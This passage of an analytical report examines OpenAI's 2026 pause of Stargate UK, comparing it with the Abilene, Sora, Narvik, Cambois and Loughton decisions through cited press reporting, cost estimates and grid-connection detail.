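OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, at a value of up to $1 trillion, according to RTÉ. In June it said it had confidentially filed for a listing, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). The date then moved back, and Friar told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

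A listed company has to disclose its large commitments to investors, which gives it a reason to avoid long contracts that it can't easily justify. This is probably why Bloomberg's reporters connected the British pause with spending restraint. But Stargate UK was too small to make much difference to the $600 billion total. On the earlier estimates, equipment and electricity for the first 8,000 GPUs would cost about £174 million a year. Over five years, at $1.35 to the pound, that is about $1.2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the total. All 31,000 GPUs would cost about $4.6 billion, less than 1 per cent. Nscale's profit and other costs would raise these figures, but not enough to change the comparison.

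### The other cuts

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Size | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | No expansion at Abilene, Texas | 600 MW | Adding the capacity at other American sites |
| 24 March | Closure of the Sora video app | about $1 million a day | Narrower focus and growing demand for computing power |
| 9 April | Pause of Stargate UK | about 17 MW at first, 67 MW in full | Regulation and the cost of energy |
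| 14 April | No direct contract with Nscale in Norway | about 115 MW | Access to Norwegian capacity through Microsoft |

### Abilene

The developer Crusoe owns Stargate's flagship data centre in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced a possible 600 MW expansion there, about nine times the power that the full British plan would have needed. On 6 March 2026 the companies were reported to have dropped the expansion after talks "dragged over financing and OpenAI's changing needs", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). The campus would stop at about 1,200 MW instead of growing to around 2,000 MW, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

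OpenAI's own explanation did not mention the financing. Sachin Katti, its head of computing infrastructure, wrote on social media the same day that OpenAI would expand at other sites it was developing in several states, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). TechRadar suggested that OpenAI might want to focus on sites suited to newer chips. These explanations can all be true, since a buyer whose needs are changing will find it harder to agree on how to finance a building designed for its old needs.

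OpenAI dropped an expansion in Texas less than six months after announcing it, even though American industry pays roughly a third of the British price for electricity and British copyright and planning law had no effect there. It was therefore willing to drop a data centre project for commercial reasons alone. Those reasons closely resemble the unfinished negotiations between OpenAI and Nscale that Business Matters had reported.

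The comparison is limited because OpenAI was choosing between American sites at Abilene. It kept the rest of the campus and promised to put the extra capacity elsewhere in the United States, but it named no alternative site in Britain. Cheap power may also be one reason the capacity stayed in America, which would be consistent with OpenAI's complaint about British energy.

Meta soon considered leasing the expansion site OpenAI had left, and Nvidia helped arrange Meta's talks with Crusoe, Bloomberg reported. Three weeks later, Microsoft was taking on what appeared to be the same Texas project, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. Argus Media was more concerned about the Texas grid, whose planners have to prepare for very large new customers that may withdraw. A developer at Cobalt Park would have faced the same risk on a smaller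 scale if it had built new halls before OpenAI signed a contract.

### Sora and the turn to business customers

Sora, an app that generated videos from written descriptions, topped the app store rankings after its launch but used a lot of computing power. On 24 March OpenAI said it would close the app, the website and the service that let other companies build on the model. It wanted to narrow its focus and concentrate its staff and computers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A spokesperson told Engadget that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney, according to Field.

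Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts Sora's running costs at about $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Equipment and electricity for the first stage of Stargate UK would have cost about $235 million a year. OpenAI could therefore have paid for the 8,000 British GPUs with the money it saved by closing Sora, an unprofitable app, and had some left over.

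OpenAI wanted to put its resources into coding tools and business customers, where it was behind. At the end of 2025 its annualised revenue was still more than twice Anthropic's, which was roughly $9 billion. But Anthropic was growing faster and overtook it in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that Anthropic had "cornered the corporate customer market with its coding tools", while OpenAI's business depended more on consumers. Google was competing for the same business customers. RTÉ reported that OpenAI responded partly by forming a partnership with four of the world's largest consulting firms to help companies move from trials to full use of its models.

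The news site Semafor connected the British pause with Abilene, Sora and OpenAI's turn to business customers. The timing supports the connection, but the turn does not by itself explain the pause, because OpenAI had proposed Stargate UK for business customers, such as banks, hospitals and government departments, that needed their data to stay in the country. Axios also reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power, which would normally be a reason to take 8,000 more chips.

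However, a shortage makes a company careful about where it invests. OpenAI can use a chip in Texas to serve customers almost anywhere. It could have used chips in Britain the same way when local demand was low, but it would have paid British prices for work that cheaper machines elsewhere could do. Stargate UK made commercial sense only if enough customers specifically needed machines in Britain.

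### Norway

OpenAI's plan for Norway is the closest comparison with Stargate UK because Nscale was the builder for both. The Norwegian site is at Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle. The partners hoped to add 290 MW to the first 230 MW, and Nscale aimed to install 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. When OpenAI announced the project in July 2025, it praised the site's "abundant hydropower" and "low-cost energy".

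Bloomberg called OpenAI an anchor customer, but OpenAI wrote only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". That is hardly firmer than its promise in Britain two months later to "explore offtake". According to Quartz (2026), a source told CNBC that OpenAI wanted about half of the 230 MW.

On 14 April 2026, five days after OpenAI paused the British project, Nscale announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional Nvidia chips at Narvik, Norway, in 2027 (ArcticToday's *Nscale announces expanded deal with Microsoft in Norway* (2026)). Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site. OpenAI had been in talks about the capacity but "didn't conclude an agreement with Nscale", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

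In Norway, therefore, capacity meant for OpenAI went to another customer. The chips were probably different, because Microsoft ordered Nvidia's newer Rubin generation for 2027, whereas Nscale had planned to install the original 100,000 by the end of 2026. In Britain there may have been no capacity to pass on, because OpenAI had not leased the 8,000 GPUs and it is unclear whether Nscale ever set any aside for it.

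OpenAI still expected to use computing power in Norway, but through Microsoft, as it already did in other countries, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* calls this more cost-effective than renting directly from Nscale.

Neither OpenAI nor Nscale has explained why a middleman would make the capacity cheaper. One plausible reason is the cost of borrowing. A developer borrows against its customers' contracts, and lenders charge less when they are confident the customer can pay. Microsoft is highly profitable, while OpenAI was losing more than it earned. Nscale's ownership was also changing. According to ITPro, it took full ownership of the joint venture behind Narvik in March, and its former partner Aker became its largest shareholder. Either OpenAI's losses or Nscale's ownership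 change could have complicated a direct contract, in Britain as much as in Norway.

In the same month, OpenAI also failed to reach a direct agreement with the same builder for a site in Narvik, Norway. This is strong evidence that British conditions were not the only obstacle, because OpenAI had praised Narvik's energy prices and British copyright law cannot have been the reason there.

But OpenAI found another way to use the Norwegian site, and its April statement proposed no alternative for Britain. A similar arrangement was conceivable, since Microsoft was also Nscale's customer at Loughton at the time. British energy prices and regulation may help to explain why OpenAI did not look for one, but they explain less well why it had no contract with Nscale in the first place.

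### Who would have used the British machines

When OpenAI announced Stargate UK, it listed the kinds of customer that might need British machines, but no orders from any of them.

In July 2025, before Stargate UK existed, OpenAI named the NHS, the bank NatWest, Oxford University and Virgin Atlantic as users of its products, according to Computer Weekly. For at least some of their work, then, these organisations did not need OpenAI's models to run in a British data centre built by Nscale. They may have kept more sensitive work, such as handling patient records, off those products. Stargate UK could have opened up the market for that work, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of its size.

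The government was the most obvious large customer. Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry and certifies its buildings, said the government could not commit enough as a client.

Rough arithmetic supports Lawrence, at least for the full plan. Britain has about half a million civil servants. If the government had covered the £174 million a year for equipment and electricity in the first stage, it would have paid about £29 a month per civil servant, close to what companies pay for a business chatbot subscription. But it would have had to buy access for the entire civil service from a single supplier, and that price excludes Nscale's staff, interest and profit. For all 31,000 GPUs, the figure would be about £112 a month per civil servant, or £674 million a year.

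The NHS employs far more people than the civil service, and banks could have shared the cost, so the government need not have used all the data centre's capacity itself. But one customer would still have had to sign a contract first. Governments can help a developer borrow by promising to buy a minimum amount of capacity for several years. The July memorandum contained no such promise. The support offered in AI Growth Zones could make a data centre cheaper or quicker to build, but it did not bring OpenAI any customers.

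As an American company, OpenAI was also an awkward supplier for the customers who cared most about sovereignty. Stargate UK suited a narrower group of customers who had to keep their data in Britain but were content to use an American model.

The consultancy Kroll is much more optimistic about demand for British data centres in general. Its report *UK Data Centers* forecasts that capacity will grow from 1.6 GW in 2024 to 6.3 GW in 2030 and finds that demand is still outpacing supply. Customers now commonly lease space before construction begins. Nscale would therefore probably not have struggled to find a tenant for a good British site. These findings are weaker evidence about Stargate UK, because overall demand includes uses such as online shopping and company records, and most of those customers don't need to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain.

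Leasing in advance also helps explain the lack of construction at Cobalt Park. If developers usually wait for a customer to sign, and OpenAI had only said it would explore signing, Nscale had little reason to build.

### McCluggage's "calculated pause"

Bill McCluggage, the former government IT official, thought the decision looked more like "a calculated pause" than a sudden setback, in Computer Weekly's summary. With OpenAI approaching a share listing, he found it "hardly surprising" that the company was taking fewer risks. Infrastructure costs were rising, the supply of advanced chips was fragile, and investors were asking how soon AI would pay off. Reports of delays and disagreements at similar American projects were another reason for caution. He thought OpenAI was being prudent "before committing to a multibillion-pound bet".

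The events before and after the pause fit this reading well. OpenAI gave investors a lower spending figure in February, dropped the Abilene expansion and Sora in March, and filed for a listing in June. It could also wait without penalty because it had no contract to break.

The pause may nevertheless have been less deliberate than "calculated" implies. The lack of activity at Cobalt Park and the reports of unfinished negotiations suggest that OpenAI had no deal within reach to hold back from. Talks with Nscale were still going on several days after the pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*. OpenAI may have missed its own date and then had to explain why.

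A general wish to reduce risk before the listing is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's enormous and growing American contracts. McCluggage could fairly answer that OpenAI needed the American capacity, but not the British, to run its business. Investors would probably forgive a large essential contract more readily than a small optional one. This is the most convincing version of the argument, but it depends as much on weak British demand as on the listing.

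OpenAI paused the project while its London operation was growing. It opened its first office outside the United States there in 2023, and its team grew from more than 100 people in July 2025 to about 200 by April 2026. After the pause, it announced a permanent office in King's Cross. The lease covers 88,500 square feet, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on it.

OpenAI would not have taken on this lease if it were cutting back everywhere. The London teams work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and on future models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. OpenAI was spending more on these priorities when it closed Sora, so the London expansion fits the same strategy. The expansion also supports McCluggage's judgement that the pause was not a retreat from Britain.

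OpenAI's announcement of a large new office four days after the pause fits less well with McCluggage's other suggestion, that the company was using the pause to put pressure on the government. But OpenAI had already described London as its future research hub in February, and may have thought it too late to use the office as leverage.

### Spending after April

OpenAI's retrenchment did not last, if measured by its total spending. On 29 April, less than three weeks after pausing the British project, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its target of securing 10 GW of American computing capacity by 2029. It said it was continuing to expand and to bring new capacity online faster.

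Bloomberg reported that this total consists of signed contracts. Most of the capacity did not yet exist. The research group Epoch AI estimated on 17 April that Abilene was operating at 0.6 GW and that construction was under way at six other American sites. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects more than 9 GW across the seven sites by 2029. The part of Abilene already running had about nine times the capacity of the full British plan.

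Adding OpenAI's adjusted operating loss to its revenue gives an estimate of its spending in the six months after the pause. The estimate leaves out some costs and includes wages and other expenses as well as computing. It also excludes what Oracle, Crusoe and other partners spent on buildings.

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | $6.7bn | $10.1bn | $16.8bn |
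| July to September | $10.0bn | $10.9bn | $20.9bn |

Spending rose by about 25 per cent between the two quarters and totalled nearly $38 billion over the six months. The first stage of Stargate UK would have added about $59 million a quarter, or 0.3 per cent of spending in the later quarter.

Revenue rose faster, by almost half in one quarter. Bloomberg reporting cited by Dina attributes this to new models, large price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credits demand for business products, after a period of slower growth. According to Brockman, most of OpenAI's revenue came from businesses by November, so the change of direction in March seems to have worked.

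OpenAI still had reasons to be careful. Anthropic reported revenue of almost $17 billion for the same quarter, although the two companies count sales through partners differently. OpenAI's annualised revenue in October was about $50 billion, which Landymore describes as $20 billion short of what it had told investors a month earlier. Public opposition to data centres was also growing in the United States. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, reports that days after the November midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres and began calling them "compute campuses".

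OpenAI nevertheless spent more in America. By the autumn its quarterly revenue was about 75 per cent higher than in the first three months of the year, yet it had still not restarted Stargate UK. A shortage of money was never a strong explanation for the pause, and it is an even weaker one for its continuation.

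## The Cambois data centre, which went ahead in the same zone

When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, QTS was already preparing to build a much larger data centre at Cambois, near Blyth, about 11 miles north of Cobalt Park. QTS, which Blackstone owns, plans to spend up to £10 billion on ten buildings with about 720 MW of capacity, according to Data Centre Review's *QTS reaffirms commitment to North East AI Growth Zone*. That is more than ten times the power needed for all 31,000 chips that OpenAI might have used. It is also over a third of Britain's existing data centre capacity, which *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), puts at roughly 2,000 MW.

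QTS went ahead with its Cambois data centre in the same region, under the same national law and in the same electricity market. But QTS is a landlord, so electricity prices and copyright law do not affect it the way they affect a company running AI models.

### From power station to building site

Blyth Power Station operated on the site from the 1950s until 2001. The land was cleared in 2003 and has been empty since, apart from mounds of ash that QTS now has to remove or reuse, according to Place North East's *Plans in for next stage of £10bn Cambois data centre*.

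Britishvolt, a start-up, had previously planned a £3.8 billion electric car battery factory on the site and promised 3,000 jobs, but it collapsed in January 2023 and made around 250 people redundant. An Australian company agreed to buy the business but did not pay in full, so the site passed to receivers, who sold it to Blackstone in 2024. Corner (2026), in *Is Blyth’s data centre another false dawn?*, recalls that ministers had praised Britishvolt warmly, and argues that Northumberland needs industries that grow locally instead of more big schemes from outside. The history is at least a good reason not to treat ministers' enthusiasm as a sign that something will get built. Blackstone is far richer than Britishvolt was, though, and QTS has got further than an announcement.

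A Northumberland County Council committee voted unanimously on 4 March 2025 to grant outline planning permission (BBC, *Data centre given green-light by council*). Outline permission approves a development in principle and leaves the details to later applications. In August 2025 the council approved the first of these, for 16 months of fencing, vegetation clearance and earthworks across 54 hectares. Morby (2025), in *Green light for £10bn data hub prep works in Northumberland*, also mentions a £110 million fund linked to the project, for jobs and growth along a local railway line. QTS started work on the site in October. In December councillors unanimously approved the detailed designs of the first two buildings (Place North East, *Unanimous approval for first Cambois data centres*).

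QTS therefore got from permission in principle to permission for actual buildings in nine months, which is quick for a project of this size.

The council approved the works in August, before the new AI Growth Zone existed, so the zone can't have been the reason the project began. Politicians still gave it some of the credit. In the QTS (2025) press release for the start of works, Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, said that "within weeks of announcing, work on the site is already starting".

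### Power from 2028, in stages

QTS has a contract for a grid connection, but most of the equipment for it has not been built. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, described its plans in *Blyth 400kV* (2026), a submission to the regulator Ofgem in May 2026. The existing Blyth substation is on a cramped site beside the sea and the Blyth estuary, and lacks room for everything the data centre and a planned offshore wind farm will need. The submission therefore proposes a temporary extension, so that the data centre can draw its first power in 2028, followed by a permanent new substation on neighbouring land.

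According to National Grid's *About the project*, the company had all the consents for the extension by November and expected to start building it that winter. The new substation should follow in 2031 if the approvals come through as National Grid expects in its *Blyth Substation Newsletter* (2026). Firm capacity, which is power the network can supply even when part of it is out of service, also depends on reinforcements elsewhere. These include a new overhead line from Carlisle to Stella, near Newcastle, and possibly another from Stella to Blyth, which National Grid had not yet confirmed was needed.

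"Secured power" accurately describes QTS's contract but somewhat overstates the state of its physical grid connection. The Cambois project went ahead despite a longer wait for power than Cobalt Park, which already had a large supply.

### QTS's answer to the pause

Within days of OpenAI's statement, QTS told reporters that it "remains committed to delivering our Cambois Data Centre project". It said it would install piling foundations for the first building that spring and did not mention energy prices or regulation. QTS had reason to reassure people, because journalists were treating the two projects as parts of one scheme.

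In March 2026, the network company Zayo Europe announced a contract to provide the campus's fibre connections. QTS also applied that year for permission to prepare the rest of the site, including the ground for the third and fourth buildings. It planned to start constructing the first building in 2026, according to its project page, *Data Centre Campus*. It expects to complete the first phase around 2029 and the whole campus in 2035, according to Place North East's *Plans in for first phase of Cambois Data Centre Campus*.

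QTS has not named a tenant. In one of its planning applications, on record by June 2026, it asked the council to change the conditions on approved plans, site access and deliveries. According to the summary on Plota's *Land At Former Power Station Site On Northern Side Of Cambois Northumberland*, the purpose is to speed up the work "to meet the requirements of potential tenants". This suggests that QTS was talking to companies with their own deadlines, and that not all of them had signed.

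A tenant could already have signed a lease in secret. Data centre customers often insist on confidentiality, and ITPro's *Pure DC announces Europe’s largest standalone hyperscale data center lease in Amsterdam* describes a very large lease whose tenant the landlord would not name. The tenants also might not be AI companies. The BBC calls Cambois a centre for AI and cloud computing, and QTS explains data centres to residents using the examples of mobile phones, online banking and medical records.

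### How a landlord differs from a buyer of computing capacity

QTS rents out buildings with electricity and cooling, and its tenants install their own computers. Nscale buys GPUs, installs them in its own or someone else's building, and sells the use of them. In August 2026 it signed a $45 billion agreement of this kind with Anthropic, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. OpenAI would also have been this kind of customer in Britain, paying to use GPUs rather than renting space for its own.

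| | Landlord, such as QTS | Buyer of computing capacity, such as OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | The use of GPUs for an agreed period |
| Who buys the GPUs | The tenant | The supplier, which recovers the cost from its customer |
| Who bears the power bill | Usually the tenant | Usually the buyer, within the price or as a separate charge |
| How long the investment runs | Decades | Roughly the life of the chips, four or five years |
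| If demand is weak | Empty halls, which other tenants might take | Chips that it must pay for and may not need |

Electricity for the finished Cambois campus would cost about £840 million a year at the central British price of £175 per MWh and an average load of 76 per cent, compared with about £300 million at the estimated American price. The growth zone discount would cut the British bill by £67 million at most. If QTS spread its £10 billion over 20 years, the buildings would cost £500 million a year before interest, so the tenants could pay more for power than QTS spends on the buildings.

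QTS can pass the electricity bill on to its tenants, but high power prices still affect it indirectly. Companies deciding where to put their computers consider rent and electricity together, so expensive power limits how many tenants QTS can attract in Britain and how much rent it can charge them. Those prices would have affected OpenAI directly from the day it took the first chips.

Who buys the chips affects the size of the risk even more. On the earlier estimates of power and cost per chip, filling 720 MW would take about 330,000 GPUs and bring the total cost, including buildings, to about £30 billion. QTS's tenants would pay about £20 billion of that and would own the chips, which lose value fastest.

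QTS has invested in assets that age slowly, whereas two generations of chips could become outdated between the start of work in 2025 and the planned completion date. The jump in energy prices in spring 2026 also mattered less to QTS, because it will have no tenants using power until 2028 at the earliest. A company due to start paying for chips in the first quarter of 2026 could not plan over such a long period.

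### If no tenant comes

QTS would earn nothing from an empty data centre, and Blackstone's investors would still want a return, but it can limit its losses by building in stages. If all ten buildings cost the same, the first two would cost about £2 billion, and QTS need not start the third until it has let them. It can also offer a hall to any large technology company, since the building is not tied to one customer's models. Computer Weekly's *Zayo provides critical connectivity infrastructure for AI cloud datacentres* reports that QTS has more than 5,000 MW under contract with customers worldwide, so one campus that was slow to fill would not ruin the company.

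Market conditions also favoured QTS in 2026. In the main American markets, only 1.4 per cent of data centre capacity was vacant in the first half of the year, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Britain is a different market with more expensive power, but the consultancy Kroll found that demand was outpacing supply there too. With so little space vacant, starting on the foundations before announcing a tenant is a fairly ordinary risk for a company backed by Blackstone.

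Nscale could also have found other customers for its chips, as the Anthropic agreement shows, but it could not have waited as long for them, because GPUs lose value every year even when unused. OpenAI was in the safest position of the three in April 2026 because it had no contract to break, whereas QTS had already won permissions and done extensive earthworks.

QTS could still stop building at Cambois. On 2 July 2026, less than three months after reaffirming its commitment to the site, it cancelled Digital Gateway, a planned data centre project in Virginia that had been through years of planning and regulatory review (Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026)). The circumstances were specific to the US, and there is no sign of a similar decision in Northumberland. But construction at Cambois has only started. Most of the £10 billion is still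 to be spent, and the later buildings will presumably depend on how quickly the first ones fill.

### How far Cambois tests OpenAI's reasons

Cambois is strong evidence against any claim that British conditions rule out large data centres, especially on planning. QTS needed far more from a council than OpenAI and Nscale would have needed for 8,000 chips in an existing hall, and got it with no votes against in March or December 2025. North Tyneside is a different planning authority, but national policy is the same.

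The comparison is almost useless on copyright. QTS doesn't train AI models or bring them into the country, so the Getty appeal and the argument over data mining are problems for its tenants. A landlord could go ahead under rules that an AI company found intolerable, as long as it had enough other kinds of customers.

The project is only partial evidence about energy prices. QTS must believe that companies will pay for British electricity from 2028 onwards, since it is risking a lot of money on it. This counts against the idea that the price is prohibitive for everyone, but it does not show that the price suited OpenAI in 2026. QTS may be hoping for cheaper power by the time the site opens, or for cloud companies whose customers will pay extra to keep their data close by.

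A large AI company taking space at Cambois would be a much better test of OpenAI's explanation. That company would buy its own chips, pay for British electricity over many years and run its models under British copyright law, so it would face nearly everything OpenAI complained about. If it signed anyway, OpenAI's explanation would be much harder to accept.

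## The Loughton data centre, which lost Microsoft as its tenant

Microsoft, unlike OpenAI, committed to renting computing capacity from Nscale in Britain. The site is at Loughton in Essex, on the north-eastern edge of London. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, after grid officials had told Nscale not to expect enough power there until the 2030s. OpenAI had not mentioned slow grid connections when it paused Stargate UK. But Nscale was to build both projects, so Loughton is evidence about whether it was ready to build Stargate UK.

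### The plan and its dates

In January 2025 Nscale said it would invest $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) in British data centres. It planned to spend the money over the years up to 2028 on both modular data centres and fixed sites, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Loughton was a key part of the plan, and later reports often gave £2 billion as the cost of Loughton alone. That figure is plausible, since 23,040 GPUs at Nvidia's British average of £92,000 each would cost about £2.1 billion, but it would leave nothing from the original pledge for other sites.

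Microsoft's part in Loughton became public in September 2025, on the same day as Stargate UK. Nscale would install 23,040 Nvidia chips for Microsoft to rent, in a 50 MW data centre that could later grow to 90 MW. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, treats Loughton as part of a $24 billion contract that also covered sites in Texas, Portugal and Norway. But Computer Weekly reported that the larger deal, for 200,000 GPUs, came in October 2025, in addition to the Loughton deal. Loughton therefore accounted for about a tenth of the chips in the two deals.

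| Date of report | Expected timing at Loughton |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Chips installed by the first quarter of 2027 |
| March 2026 | Opening in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Grid connection too late for a 2027 opening |
| August 2026 | Nscale still aiming for 2027, using another source of power |
| October 2026 | No adequate grid power until the 2030s |

The March date is earlier than the September one. Nscale may have meant to open the building before installing all the chips, or Computer Weekly may have repeated an older target.

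The Telegraph revealed the delay to the grid connection in July. Nscale had planning permission and still expected to get 90 MW eventually, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. It had also talked to Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells can generate electricity on site from natural gas. In August Nscale was still looking at other sources of power to keep to its 2027 schedule, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*.

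### The Guardian's March 2026 investigation

In March 2026 The Guardian examined announcements of AI investment in Britain and reported that the Loughton site was still a scaffolding yard, 14 months after Nscale's first announcement. It also found that no contract backed an announced investment of £1.9 billion. This was probably Nscale's $2.5 billion pledge, since the two amounts are roughly equal.

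The site's use as a scaffolding yard makes an opening in late 2026 very hard to believe. QTS has allowed more than two years for similar work at Cambois. Nscale may already have done some work, because a developer can design a building, obtain permission and order equipment before it clears the land. Modular construction might also have saved some time. Even so, Loughton was probably behind schedule before anyone outside the company knew about the grid delay, so the grid may not have been the only cause.

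The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that it was not actively auditing the commitments. This had some justification, since companies were promising their own money and could change their plans. But ministers had added up these promises and published the total as an achievement. The £22 billion that Microsoft pledged in September 2025 included Loughton, which at Nvidia's average would account for about a tenth of it. Microsoft could still spend that money elsewhere in Britain, but the department would have no way of knowing without auditing the pledges.

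### Microsoft's withdrawal

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent capacity at Loughton. Microsoft confirmed this the next day, according to *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle.

Microsoft said that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale and that "this decision relates to a single site". The statement, quoted in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026), does not include a reason for the decision, and Dina noted that the Telegraph did not give one either. Patrizio and other reporters attributed the withdrawal to the delayed power supply.

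They are very probably right. Microsoft kept its other agreements with Nscale, which include more than 66,000 chips in Portugal and a letter of intent for a campus in West Virginia, so it had not lost interest in AI data centres or in Nscale. The problem was specific to Loughton, and the most likely reason is the electricity supply.

Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue". It said its other contracts were unaffected and that it remained committed to Loughton, where it was exploring alternative sources of power. It was also looking at other British sites.

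The network operator's position was reported secondhand. According to Wheatley, grid officials told Nscale that they could not supply adequate power until the 2030s. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the technology site The Register put the date in the early to mid-2030s. These accounts do not explain which equipment was lacking, or whether Nscale could have had part of the 90 MW sooner.

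Nscale was partly responsible for the delay at Loughton. It could not build substations for London, but it chose the site and announced an opening date without a grid connection that could meet it. *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a July article in The Next Web that overlooks this: "Nscale's problem is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's". QTS has a contract for first power at Cambois in 2028, for a campus eight times as large, so location can evidently matter more than size in how soon a British data centre gets power.

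Collins (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* that Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced for Loughton. OpenAI had already paused its project. Together, Microsoft and OpenAI had been the named customers for 92 per cent of the British GPUs that Nscale advertised in September 2025.

Microsoft's exit also makes the contrast between its commitment and OpenAI's promise to "explore" less clear. A customer that signs a contract for computing capacity may still be able to leave if the builder is late. Microsoft's terms at Loughton are not public, but Nscale's contract with Anthropic in West Virginia lets Anthropic terminate if the site does not start operating on time.

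### How a large user gets a grid connection

A large electricity user in Britain usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer applies for a certain number of megawatts. Most apply to the company that runs the regional network, which in Essex is UK Power Networks. The largest can ask NESO, the national system operator, for a direct connection to the high-voltage transmission network.
2. Engineers check whether the lines and substations could carry the extra load, even with some equipment out of service. If the load would strain the transmission network, the regional company has to involve NESO and National Grid.
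3. The network company makes an offer, with a price, a date and a list of any upgrades that it must finish first.
4. The developer accepts, pays or guarantees part of the cost, and takes a place in the queue.
5. The network company builds the upgrades and the connection, then switches on the supply, sometimes in stages.

The upgrades usually determine the date. A new substation takes years to plan and build, and several customers may be waiting for the same one.

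The queue grew partly because of its own rules. Network companies traditionally handled projects in the order they applied. An application cost little compared with a data centre, and a project could keep its place for years without making progress. Developers therefore had good reason to apply early, and at several sites even if they intended to build at only one. The AI boom then brought many more applicants. The 125 gigawatts of requests that The Next Web reported for June 2025 is more than twice Britain's highest winter demand, so most of those projects will never be built at the size requested.

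Speculative projects delay a serious project behind them even if they are eventually dropped. Until then, engineers have to plan as though they might be built, which adds to the list of upgrades needed first.

In April 2025 Ofgem approved a reform that gives priority to ready projects. Developers must show, for example, that they have rights to the land. New power stations and batteries must also fit the government's plan for clean electricity. NESO can remove stalled projects from the front of the queue or move them back, and engineers can drop upgrades that only those projects needed.

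The reform was aimed mainly at generators, which then made up most of the queue, and it does not add any wires. It should help most where inactive projects have reserved the network's capacity, and much less where the equipment is at its limit. Loughton had planning permission and, until October, a tenant, so it would have looked more ready than most projects. But if Nscale is right that the problem is London-wide, a better place in the queue might not have been enough.

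### The price of power and the date of its arrival

OpenAI complained about the cost of energy, whereas Nscale, at Loughton, could not get enough electricity at any price. Politicians and journalists often treat both as the same British energy problem, but they have different remedies. Loughton needed an earlier grid connection, which would not have made power at Cobalt Park any cheaper.

The date when power becomes available can affect a company's finances far more than the price of electricity. At full power, a 50 MW data centre uses 438,000 MWh a year. On the central estimates used earlier, £175 per MWh in Britain and £63 in the United States, Loughton would have paid about £49 million a year more for electricity than an American site. The equipment, at £92,000 per GPU spread over five years, would have cost about £424 million a year. A year with the chips installed but no power would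 therefore have cost more than eight times the extra annual spending on electricity.

This is the worst case, because Nscale could send the chips to another site rather than install them in a building without power. But a tenant that has planned to serve customers from 2027 has to find capacity elsewhere rather than wait until the 2030s, by which time Nvidia will have released several newer generations of chips. Nscale's talks about gas fuel cells suggest that it, too, cared more about getting power early than getting it cheaply.

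Loughton had a committed tenant but too little power. The Newcastle site, Cobalt Park, appears to have had enough power, going by its owner's figures, but no tenant had committed to it. The grid delay at Loughton therefore does little to support OpenAI's explanation of the pause, even though both projects ran into trouble in the same year.

### Nscale's record

Josh Payne, an Australian entrepreneur, founded Nscale in 2024 as an offshoot of Arkon Energy, which provided power and buildings for cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn digital currency by running computers day and night, so they look for cheap electricity. Nscale inherited a hydropowered data centre site at Glomfjord in Norway from Arkon. Experience of finding cheap electricity was useful for an AI company, but it was less relevant to Loughton, where the difficulty was getting a large and reliable supply from a crowded network.

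British ministers promoted Nscale when it was still a very small business. They mentioned it in passing in speeches from the start of 2025, and on 16 September the government named it in two press releases, one about OpenAI and one about Loughton, Computer Weekly found. Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $21.3 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026).

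Investors then gave it a great deal of money.

| Date | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
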